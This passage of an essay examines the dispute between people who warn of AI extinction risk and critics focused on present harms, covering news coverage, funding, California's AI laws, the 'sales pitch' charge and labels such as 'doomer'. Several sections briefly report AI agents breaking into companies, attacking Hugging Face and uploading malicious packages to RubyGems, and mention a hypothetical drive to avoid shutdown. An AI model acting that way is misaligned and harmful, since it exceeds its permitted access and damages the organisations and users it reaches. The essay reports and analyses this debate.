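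On current evidence, hearing about extinction probably doesn't make people care less about present harms, or does so only slightly. It would be useful to have an independent replication with longer exposure that also asked people about their priorities.

### Column inches and searches

It is more plausible that talk of extinction crowds out present harms in newspapers than in readers' minds, because a front page has room for only a few stories. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines about ChatGPT as evidence that alarmist coverage often has existential themes. But that research doesn't show whether editors would have printed more about present harms without those stories.

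Internet searches are an indirect measure of what the public noticed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on a review from late 2023. The review used Google data to test whether that spring's rise in interest in extinction had reduced interest in 14 other topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright, Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute. It assumed that general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, and tried to isolate the additional effect of interest in extinction.

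Ten of the 14 topics showed no clear effect. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 of a standard deviation and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. The author, who works in AI governance and leans towards the extinction-risk camp, acknowledged only copyright as a possible exception, but the fall for "AI ethics" is also statistically distinguishable from zero by the review's own figures. The statistical model is crude, and the author admitted that other influences could have distorted the results.

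Some critics of the extinction-risk camp, including Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers faster that spring, probably because journalists who report a frightening prediction want somebody to dispute it. For example, the warnings Lennard objected to in her article gave her an occasion to write about data centres and weapons.

More recent search data suggest that too few people were interested in extinction for it to have drawn much attention away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters of 2023 and the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news reports about a present harm prompted people to look it up. The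 parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, were suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

But we can't infer what editors left out from what readers searched for. The claim about news coverage remains unproven, though it would be fairly easy to test by counting stories about, say, hiring software in the weeks before and after 8 September 2026.

### Who would have had the money?

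The difference in funding is large. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade, rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading leading institutions that existential risk from AI was a serious danger. The money also paid to train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions more than $600 million that went to one organisation, the Future of Life Institute. That is over 160 times the $3.7 million with which Gebru started her institute.

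A large gap in funding doesn't show that one side took money from the other. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* dates the $600 million to 2024, but that was when the journalist Brendan Bordelon reported it. Most of it came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021. At about the same time, he gave another fortune to Covid relief in India. If he hadn't supported work on existential risk, he might well have spent more on medicine, and nothing suggests that he would have funded research on biased software instead.

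The foundations that pay for work on present harms didn't cut back after the warnings of 2023 either. The Ford Foundation promised the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 ($114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so these increases may partly reflect earlier priorities. But in November 2023 ten foundations said they would spend more than $200 million on present harms, and in October 2025 a group of ten committed $500 million over five years to a similar programme called Humanity AI.

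Work on extinction is more likely to displace work on present harms when both need the same scarce resources. Roytburg and Miller include talent among the things that critics say extinction takes from present harms, and a doctoral student can write only one thesis. Scholarships for AI safety reduce research on discrimination if they attract students who would otherwise have studied it, but not if those students would have gone to work for a bank. Asking new safety researchers what they would have done otherwise would help to settle whether such displacement is happening.

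Governments also have limited budgets, and Britain provides the best evidence for the critics. In 2023 it set aside £100 million for a taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute was dropping a present harm to concentrate on dangers it considered more serious, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. But those dangers also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which AI already makes worse, and ministers presented the change as a matter of national security, not human survival. Talk of extinction was therefore at most part of the reason for dropping bias.

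The evidence shows that the extinction-risk camp has had much richer donors, but not that present-harm groups would have received the money instead.

### Two laws in two weeks

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that fear of extinction already shapes policy. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the "risk of extinction" warning to the European Parliament in September 2023, and that the Commission later chose Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. Some of their examples are weaker. For instance, they say Marc Andreessen's ties to the vice president helped bring the existential-risk agenda into American policymaking, though Andreessen had called the fear a moral panic.

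These examples show that people who worry about extinction have influence. To show distraction, Bareis and colleagues would also need an example of a law on present harms that failed or was weakened because of that influence. Europe's AI Act is not such a law. The Commission proposed it in 2021, mostly to govern uses such as hiring, policing and welfare, and the extinction warnings came during the negotiations. The final 2024 text kept rules on those uses and added duties for the makers of powerful general-purpose models. One of these duties is to publish a summary of the training data, similar to what Gebru and her co-authors had demanded in their reply to the pause letter.

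Swoboda and colleagues use California to argue that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the largest models and made their developers liable for catastrophes. He said SB 1047 might burden the state's companies and that it overlooked smaller models, which could be just as dangerous. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the facts are easy to check. The example shows that laws on present harms can pass when a bill on catastrophe fails, but a better test would be what happens to such laws when a bill on catastrophe passes.

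On 29 September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so it covers events far smaller than extinction. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. They must also remind users they know to be children every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

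The first law didn't prevent the second. But on the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed two other bills about present harms. One would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, and he objected that it would burden businesses that used harmless tools. The other would have limited children's access to companion chatbots, and he feared it would amount to a ban. His objection to the employment bill resembles the one he had made to SB 1047. In California, the main obstacle to both kinds of law seems to have been the worry that regulation would hurt business.

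Signing SB 53 may have made the vetoes easier, because a governor who has just approved a widely praised AI law has less to fear from being called soft on the industry. People outside his office can't easily test that.

A single political decision has also set back efforts on both concerns. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as tests of the most powerful models. Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

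Talk of extinction has more clearly displaced present harms from meeting agendas. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British government said that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with present harms. That division is reasonable if those processes work, but a critic who has waited years for her government to act on biased software might doubt that they do.

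Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing prejudice from a model's training data may reduce discrimination but do little to prevent an AI takeover, so a regulator with few staff may have to choose which problem to work on. Still, the legislative record offers little evidence that laws about catastrophe have replaced laws about present harms.

### Jobs and children first

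Some people in the extinction-risk camp now think that talk of present harms would serve their cause better than talk of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* is the fullest statement of this view. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They say that they want to mobilise the public, and that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act themselves.

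Trippenbach and colleagues think such warnings fail with most other people for three reasons. People avoid reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI rapidly improving itself seem absurd. They also find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages and asked which was most likely, and which least likely, to make the person do something such as sign a petition. Each person saw each message about three times on average. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might call everything important.

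Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last of the six, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test only compared the themes with one another, so one had to come last even if all 18 messages would have persuaded people. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. One badly received message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health, and the same could have happened to existential risk. People's answers about what would move them are also a poor guide to what they will do. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the worry with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

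The authors' interest in campaigning affects the result in two ways. They believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want their own side's message to fail. But organisations that advise on communication benefit if the old message needs replacing.

People's behaviour provides some independent support. The July 2026 forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which makes the same case, notes that some town meetings about data centres have had to move outdoors to fit everyone in, and contrasts them with the world's largest AI safety protest. The post also says a Seismic survey found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. That figure is doubtful, because Trippenbach and colleagues, citing Seismic's research among other polls, say such concern was holding steady at around 60 percent. The two claims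 can't both be right unless the surveys asked different questions.

People may be able to worry about present harms and extinction at the same time. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the same story in favour of safety rules worked with all of them. It began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face attack and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and the firm was testing which messages persuade people, not what they believe unprompted. Still, if worrying about one kind of harm made people worry less about the other, a story that combined them should have done badly.

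This strategy reverses the distraction argument, because it uses present harms to draw attention to extinction. Critics of present harms could gain from it, since they lack the extinction-risk camp's money and access to lawmakers. They could also find it cynical, because someone who joins a campaign to protect her job may end up supporting a treaty against superintelligence. Such a treaty would not help a graduate whom today's software has already replaced.

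## Are warnings of extinction a sales pitch?

Many critics suspect that AI companies, like campaigners, choose the messages that persuade people. Companies ordinarily play down the dangers of their products, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have said for years that AI might kill everyone, and investors have kept giving them money. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, explains that this might make commercial sense because people who believe AI could end civilisation will also believe it can deal with their emails. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the people who give them intend that.

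### One premise, two conclusions

The usual name for this is criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong", for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Promoters announce that an invention will soon transform society, and some critics accept this claim and argue only that the transformation will be terrible. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw quotes Vinsel's complaint that such critics "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes".

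Vinsel's word can also fit critics of present harms, since he wasn't writing mainly about extinction. His examples included self-driving cars, genetic engineering and cryptocurrencies, and he was especially hard on academics who won grants to study the social effects of inventions that barely worked. Someone who believes a company's claim that its software can replace lawyers, and then warns that lawyers will lose their jobs, is also spreading the company's message.

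Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make a similar argument about AI. According to KQED's summary, they see the "boosters" who promise wonders from AI and the doomers as two sides of the same coin, because both say it is immensely powerful. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

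The two sides do share that premise, but it may be true. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that a little uranium contained an enormous amount of energy, and they were right. Doomers also accept only half of the seller's claim, that AI will be powerful but not that it will be obedient. Joseph Bernstein, a journalist quoted in Techdirt, argues that panic about manipulation on Facebook helped the company, since advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. That machine would do what its buyer wanted. A company that buys AI wants the same obedience, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey.

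Richard Seymour makes a version of this charge in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), where he argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may say that it "wants" a high score, because this predicts its behaviour in the situations they have tested. In his view, criti-hype begins when they take this to mean that the machine has a real drive, which could then produce others, such as a drive to avoid being switched off.

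That is a fair warning against claiming to know from one experiment how a model will behave in every setting. It is less reassuring about the danger, because a chess program can beat you without wanting to win. Seymour also says that a model doesn't actively persist over time, but the agents that companies build from these models can keep notes and leave messages for one another, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did.

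A critic can distrust the AI companies and still believe the danger is real. Eight days before it published Seymour's essay, Jacobin published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). Lovely thinks that AI poses existential risks, in which he includes extreme disruption of work, and that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power.

Bender also objects to how journalists choose their experts. Prospect quotes her as regretting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Reporters tend to believe people from the industry whether they promise great benefits or predict disaster, and to treat everyone else as a professional sceptic. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* responded "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton backed Evan Hubinger's estimate on the programme.

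Many of the scenarios depend on epidemics or armies, and Bender is right that building language models doesn't make anyone an expert on either. But outsiders can be wrong about the technology. In *"The AI Con" Con*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog complains that Bender and Hanna's book describes what AI could do in 2020, and that they admit they don't use the systems they criticise.

The phrase "sales pitch" covers three different accusations:

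- People who warn of extinction don't believe it.
- They believe it, but their warnings make money for AI companies.
- Their warnings lead to rules that favour the largest companies.

### Do they mean it?

The warnings are older than the companies. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI began. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of disasters that included an attack by AI (Smith, 2026, *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*). Altman may have changed his mind since, but OpenAI had no chatbot to sell then, so he didn't invent the fear to advertise ChatGPT.

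Many of the people who give these warnings have no AI product to sell. Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Techdirt that this can make them worse, because Altman at least markets real products, while for Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris panic is the product and the source of their income. Nonprofits do need donors, and frightened people may give more. But the need for money doesn't explain why a professor with a secure job would join in, or why people leave well-paid jobs to warn the public. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

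At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that the model had done badly in safety tests, and that Altman has signalled that OpenAI won't list its own shares while safety risks are mounting. A sceptic might remember GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* says that its eventual release led only to more curiosity about the company.

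But OpenAI's fear that GPT-2 wrote too convincingly made the model look capable. Failing a safety test is much worse publicity, and the delay gives competitors time to win customers. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI takes some danger seriously. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI fears extinction, because its agents had just attacked Hugging Face and it also had lawsuits and regulators to worry about.

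The best evidence of insincerity is that the companies keep building. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic said that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Safety research may need people more than computers, but 6 percent still seems little for a company whose head of alignment research is as worried as Hubinger.

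Smith suggests that a sincere person might build the technology anyway because they think somebody else will if they don't, or because they hope that an AI that doesn't kill them will make them immortal. Seymour accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger speak in good faith, and says that for such people "the risk is the justification". OpenAI's founders partly justified starting the company by their fear of what Google would do with DeepMind. This reasoning is convenient for people who already want to build AI, but they may still sincerely believe it.

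Some executives may not care whether their warnings are true, which would make them neither sincere nor liars. Tech Policy Press argues that people who create hype are often indifferent to its truth, because investors urge founders to describe their products as ambitiously as possible. That doesn't explain Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop those companies from building what they are promising. The charge of insincerity fails against the extinction-risk camp in general, and nobody has proved it of any particular executive, though the gap between what the companies say and what they do is a fair reason to ask.

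### Does fear make money?

Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*. About half of the 2026 revenue came in the last three of those months, a rate of roughly $67 billion a year. The company was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion, which is 30 times that annual rate and twice its valuation in the previous funding round. Investors pay such a price only if they expect a company to become far larger, so Anthropic gains a great deal when they believe AI will be immensely powerful.

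Belief in extinction may not benefit AI companies. According to the writer Cory Doctorow, quoted by Willison (2025), these companies promise investors that AI can do your job, so your boss can fire you and split your salary with the AI company. That promise requires AI that follows instructions. If Doctorow is right, predictions of mass unemployment are closer to the sales pitch than predictions of extinction. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment.

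Talk of extinction seems to fail as a message to the public. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which only 16 percent of Americans expected AI to be good for society and 40 percent expected it to be bad. Smith compares the companies to a salesman whose microwave cooks your dinner perfectly, paralyses your family and might destroy the human race. Investors didn't obviously welcome the September warnings either, since AI shares came under pressure after them. If talk of extinction sold AI, few people would have a better reason to encourage it than Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry. Yet he called the fears a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

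Anthropic did put the warning in its prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company before they buy its shares. The version that leaked in September says advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Of its 261 pages, 80 cover risks and 48 describe the business. In the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, 38 of 277 pages cover risks. The longer version that Anthropic filed publicly in October kept the warning and had 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

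The risk warnings in the prospectus are poor evidence for either side. American law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, told CBS News that long lists of them are common. The Japanese writer Masayuki Hatta, quoted by yomoyomo, points out that such warnings can also protect a company against later lawsuits, so they don't prove that it takes safety seriously. But it would also be strange to put a sales pitch in a list of reasons the shares might lose value. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that the prospectus's warnings about misbehaving models gave small investors "every reason to question that path".

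The prospectus contains a more plausible pitch elsewhere. Anthropic says that it believes in building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI, and that "the market will reward it". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* says the public filing suggests that Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with the danger. If customers fear AI in general but trust Anthropic, the warnings help the company. The Straits Times cites research going back to the 1940s which found that admitting a weakness can make an argument more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. A bank might well prefer a supplier that is frank about its product's faults, but it is unclear how many customers think this way.

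Warnings about smaller dangers can be much better advertisements than warnings of extinction, because nobody can use a power to exterminate humanity or check whether a future system will have it. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release because it could find unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access to a few approved companies, including Apple and Amazon. The same ability made Mythos useful, since a company that finds a flaw first can repair it. People could also check the claim, because whoever maintains the software can confirm that the flaw is there.

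### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen took his comparison with Baptists and bootleggers from the economist Bruce Yandle, who described in 1983 how moral reformers and people who profit from a ban can both support it. The two groups didn't have to cooperate or even like each other. Politicians could help the bootleggers while citing only the Baptists' reasons. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* similarly suggested in 2023 that doomers might have reached their conclusions in good faith while others exploited them.

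Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. It could happen in AI because many of the costs of following a rule are the same for companies of every size. Suppose the law requires an audit that costs $10 million. A company with $33 billion in revenue would spend 0.03 percent of it on the audit, but a start-up with $50 million would spend 20 percent. The large company could welcome the rule even if it thought the audit was useless. Legislators can prevent this by exempting small companies. The main duties in California's SB 53, for example, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

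If the largest companies want regulation to protect them from competitors, they should support strict rules when somebody proposes them. Mostly they haven't.

| Proposal | What it would require | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's AI Act | Strict duties for high-risk systems | In 2022 OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself |
| Licences for the most capable models | Permission from a government agency | Altman proposed them to the US Senate in 2023 |
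| California's SB 1047 | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophes | In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic obtained changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | In 2025 Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |

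The licences Altman proposed are the critics' best example, since a company that already had lawyers and a famous model could get one more easily than a newcomer could. But OpenAI resisted the stricter rules that legislators actually wrote. Andreessen had called the heads of AI companies bootleggers, meaning that they would profit from regulation. Yet in 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's investment firm both helped to fund a political group that campaigns against candidates who want strict regulation of AI.

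Anthropic fits the model better. SB 53 mostly requires what the company was already doing, so Anthropic had to change little, while its competitors had to do the same things. But a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would also have supported the bill. The model is hard to test here because it predicts that moral and selfish motives will lead to the same behaviour.

It is more reasonable to be suspicious of a slowdown that the companies arrange among themselves, as Dario Amodei and others proposed in September 2026. yomoyomo wonders whether it would shut out latecomers and amount to a cartel of American companies. In most industries, competitors are not allowed to agree to produce less, because they would save money at their customers' expense. AI companies that slowed down together could keep their lead and spend less on racing one another. Anthropic alone plans to spend $518 billion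 on data centres and chips.

If independent inspectors enforced such an agreement on the leading companies and smaller ones could catch up, it would be hard to explain as a way of making money. The critics would have a strong case if the leading companies enforced it themselves and nobody could overtake them.

### When motive matters

Even if every warning of extinction came from a marketing department, the danger might be real. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but houses do burn down. Dismissing the warnings as a sales pitch would be what C. S. Lewis called Bulverism, the habit of assuming that someone is wrong and explaining only how they came to their view. A reader of deBoer's newsletter brought up the term in a comment on an essay that traced dreams of an AI utopia to a craving to escape ordinary life.

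Motive does matter when we have to take somebody's word for something. A warning is informative only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when there was no danger. Suppose you think there is a 5 percent chance that some danger is real, which is odds of 5 to 95. A chief executive would warn of it with 90 percent probability if it was real, but with 80 percent probability even if it wasn't, because the warning is good for business. After hearing the warning, you should multiply your odds by the ratio of those two figures:

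(5 / 95) × (0.90 / 0.80) ≈ 0.059

This is a probability of 5.6 percent, so the warning has told you almost nothing. Now suppose a professor with nothing to gain would give the warning with 60 percent probability if the danger was real and 20 percent if it wasn't:

(5 / 95) × (0.60 / 0.20) ≈ 0.158

Your estimate should rise to 13.6 percent. The figures are invented, but the same calculation explains why Coxon's resignation is better evidence than an executive's speech, at least about what each of them believes.

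A speaker's interests should count against only the part of a claim that we can't check. Outsiders can't see the internal results that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI cites on self-improving AI, so it matters that his company is trying to raise money. Anyone can challenge Joseph Carlsmith's six premises, and his employer's opinions don't make them weaker.

People who dismiss the danger can have motives too. Huang sells chips to the companies that a slowdown would restrain, so his description of the fears as a distraction warrants as much skepticism as Altman's warnings. He added that if the laboratories can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", and he had less to gain from saying that because those laboratories are his customers.

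## What happens when the two groups are treated as one?

Jensen Huang can dismiss the fear of extinction and still want to shut down careless laboratories, because an AI agent can break into a company's computers without threatening humanity's survival. But he is hard to classify if the only categories are doomers and their opponents.

### One answer to every complaint

People who use one word for both worries can answer one and think they have answered the other. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, gives Senator Bernie Sanders as its first example of "AI doomerism". In October 2025, Sanders's committee staff published a report warning that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The article replies that climate campaigners predicted ice-free Arctics and drowned cities by dates that have now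 passed. It also points out that the environmental writer Bill McKibben signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

None of this is relevant to whether employers will replace their accountants. A better objection was that Sanders's staff had used ChatGPT to work out which jobs AI could do. Someone who had treated the forecast as a claim about jobs might have looked at how they made it. It would also be a mistake to treat a bad forecast of job losses as a reason to think that people could control a superintelligence.

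### From belief to identity

In his 2009 essay "Keep Your Identity Small", the programmer and investor Paul Graham argued that people reason badly about politics and religion because their opinions on these subjects have become part of their identity. Some people in the extinction-risk camp object to "doomer" for the same reason. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can change their mind when the evidence changes, but once they are a doomer, they belong to a group and may lose friends by doing so. Their opponents become a group too, and both groups start to judge arguments by which side they help.

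The sociologist Howard Becker described a stronger version of this in his 1963 book *Outsiders*, which drew on his research on marijuana smokers and dance musicians. He argued that an act is deviant only because people make a rule against it and apply that rule to someone. The label can then become what Becker called a master status, the thing others notice first about a person. It may also push people towards others with the same label, which makes the label more accurate. Geoffrey Hinton has often warned about unemployment, but a reader who knows him as a doomer may remember only what he said about extinction.

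Becker's theory fits doomers only in part. The word may damage their credibility, but it hasn't made them outcasts. The people Becker studied could be arrested or lose their jobs, while many people called doomers have well-paid jobs at AI companies, and some of them brief lawmakers.

Fear of extinction may be starting to divide liberals from conservatives, as we would expect if it were becoming a political identity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Other polls show less of a split. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken on 13–15 September, in which 17 percent of people on each side said that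 AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, though 26 percent on the left and 17 percent on the right called the risk "significant". The word "doomer" may have had little to do with any split, because President Trump had been telling his supporters that the danger was a hoax.

### Judging everyone by one person

Opponents of a group often pick its strangest member to represent it. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who compares the doomers' way of thinking to erotic Harry Potter fan fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky did write a very long Harry Potter story to teach reasoning, but the arguments of Joseph Carlsmith, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton don't depend on it.

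Mock's better criticism is that doomers expect powerful people to behave sensibly. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its AI for mass surveillance or for drones that kill without human approval. According to Mock, doomers had spent years warning about machines that disobey their makers and hadn't considered what Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would do with AI that obeys. That is a fair complaint about some doomers, but others have worried for years about small groups using AI to seize power.

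People can judge a group by a violent member even more easily than by an eccentric one. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that people who expect an apocalypse are more willing to take extreme action, and that executives should stop warning of one unless they develop AI as carefully as such a warning requires.

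The worry is reasonable, because a few people do act on what they hear. But 17 percent of American adults is more than 40 million people, and nearly all of those who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity have never attacked anyone. The attack is also not evidence for or against the warnings. If they are true, asking people to keep quiet about them does harm that Abrams would need to weigh against the risk of violence.

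### Who gets to be an expert

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for the way scientists separate science from other activities to gain or protect authority. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science differently because he was competing with different people. Tyndall stressed that science was useful when he compared it with religion, but that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering.

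Critics of AI cast each other as outside serious research. *Big bang, low bar* recalls that in 2023 *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought claims of existential risk sounded "closer to a religion than research", a week after *Nature* had contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks. Emily Bender, by contrast, complains that journalists put the industry's critics in the "sceptics box", *Prospect* reports.

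The extinction-risk camp can change its description of an expert to suit its opponent, as Tyndall did. It can answer an ethicist by saying that Hinton and Jacob Coxon have built these systems, and an investor by saying that Bengio doesn't work for an AI company. Both facts are relevant, but a group that values closeness to the industry in one argument and distance from it in the next is choosing its experts by their conclusions. Gieryn's work doesn't imply that every line between experts and non-experts is arbitrary, and some people do know more than others. Readers deciding whom to believe would do better to ask what each person knows about the particular claim.

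When outsiders treat all the critics as one group, each critic has more reason to explain how they differ from the others. Gary Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he and many doomers wanted the AI companies to slow down. Yet his essay is about the harm he thinks doomers have done. He says that by announcing that AGI was near, they gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He may be right, though he doesn't try to measure their influence. A reader of the essay could easily miss how much he and the doomers agree about what the companies should do.

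### What experiments on labels have found

Climate researchers have argued about the labels "alarmist" and "denier" for years. Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman reviewed the subject in 2015 and argued that such labels deepen divisions and hide the variety of people's views. They had much more evidence about how people use the words than about how the words affect readers.

Experiments on related labels give mixed results. In 2013 Nadia Bashir and colleagues at the University of Toronto found that people thought of typical environmentalists and feminists as eccentric and militant, and were less willing to adopt behaviour recommended by an activist who fitted this stereotype. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist. Participants found him about as credible when he argued for action on climate change as when he only described a finding,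 except when he called for more nuclear power stations. Michael Wood found in 2016 that calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" didn't make people less likely to believe it.

Together, the experiments suggest that an unpleasant stereotype can put people off a cause, but that a label alone may do little. These findings may not apply to "doomer", because people have had decades to form an image of an environmentalist, while many have never met an AI doomer or heard the term. Researchers could easily test the label directly by showing two groups the same complaint about biased hiring software, and describing its author to one group as an AI critic and to the other as an AI doomer. Until somebody does this, the claim that the label hurts critics of present harms is plausible but unproven.

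### Deniers

The insults for the other side have the same fault. *The Nation* called its targets "AI risk deniers" in the headline of David Futrelle's article. Much of Futrelle's evidence concerns break-ins that had already happened. Anthropic's agents had broken into four companies and Meta's into one, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached RubyGems, a store of code that programmers use worldwide. The researchers who uncovered the RubyGems incident said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

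It would be fair to call someone a "denier" for insisting that no AI agent had ever broken into a company, because such break-ins are well documented. But Futrelle goes from the break-ins to Coxon's warning of extinction, for which there is no comparable record. A person could accept that all the break-ins happened and still think extinction very unlikely. Calling that person a denier implies that the risk of extinction is as well established as climate change, where the basic facts have been settled for decades.

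"Capability denier" is narrower, so it is easier to check. It means someone who refuses to accept what AI systems can already do, such as a person who still said that AI can't find serious flaws in software. It wouldn't fit Bender merely for saying that language models don't understand what they write, which is a separate question from what they can do. It is unfair to use the label for anyone who doubts that current progress will lead to superintelligence, since that is a forecast about capabilities nobody has seen.

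### Do the same people have both worries?

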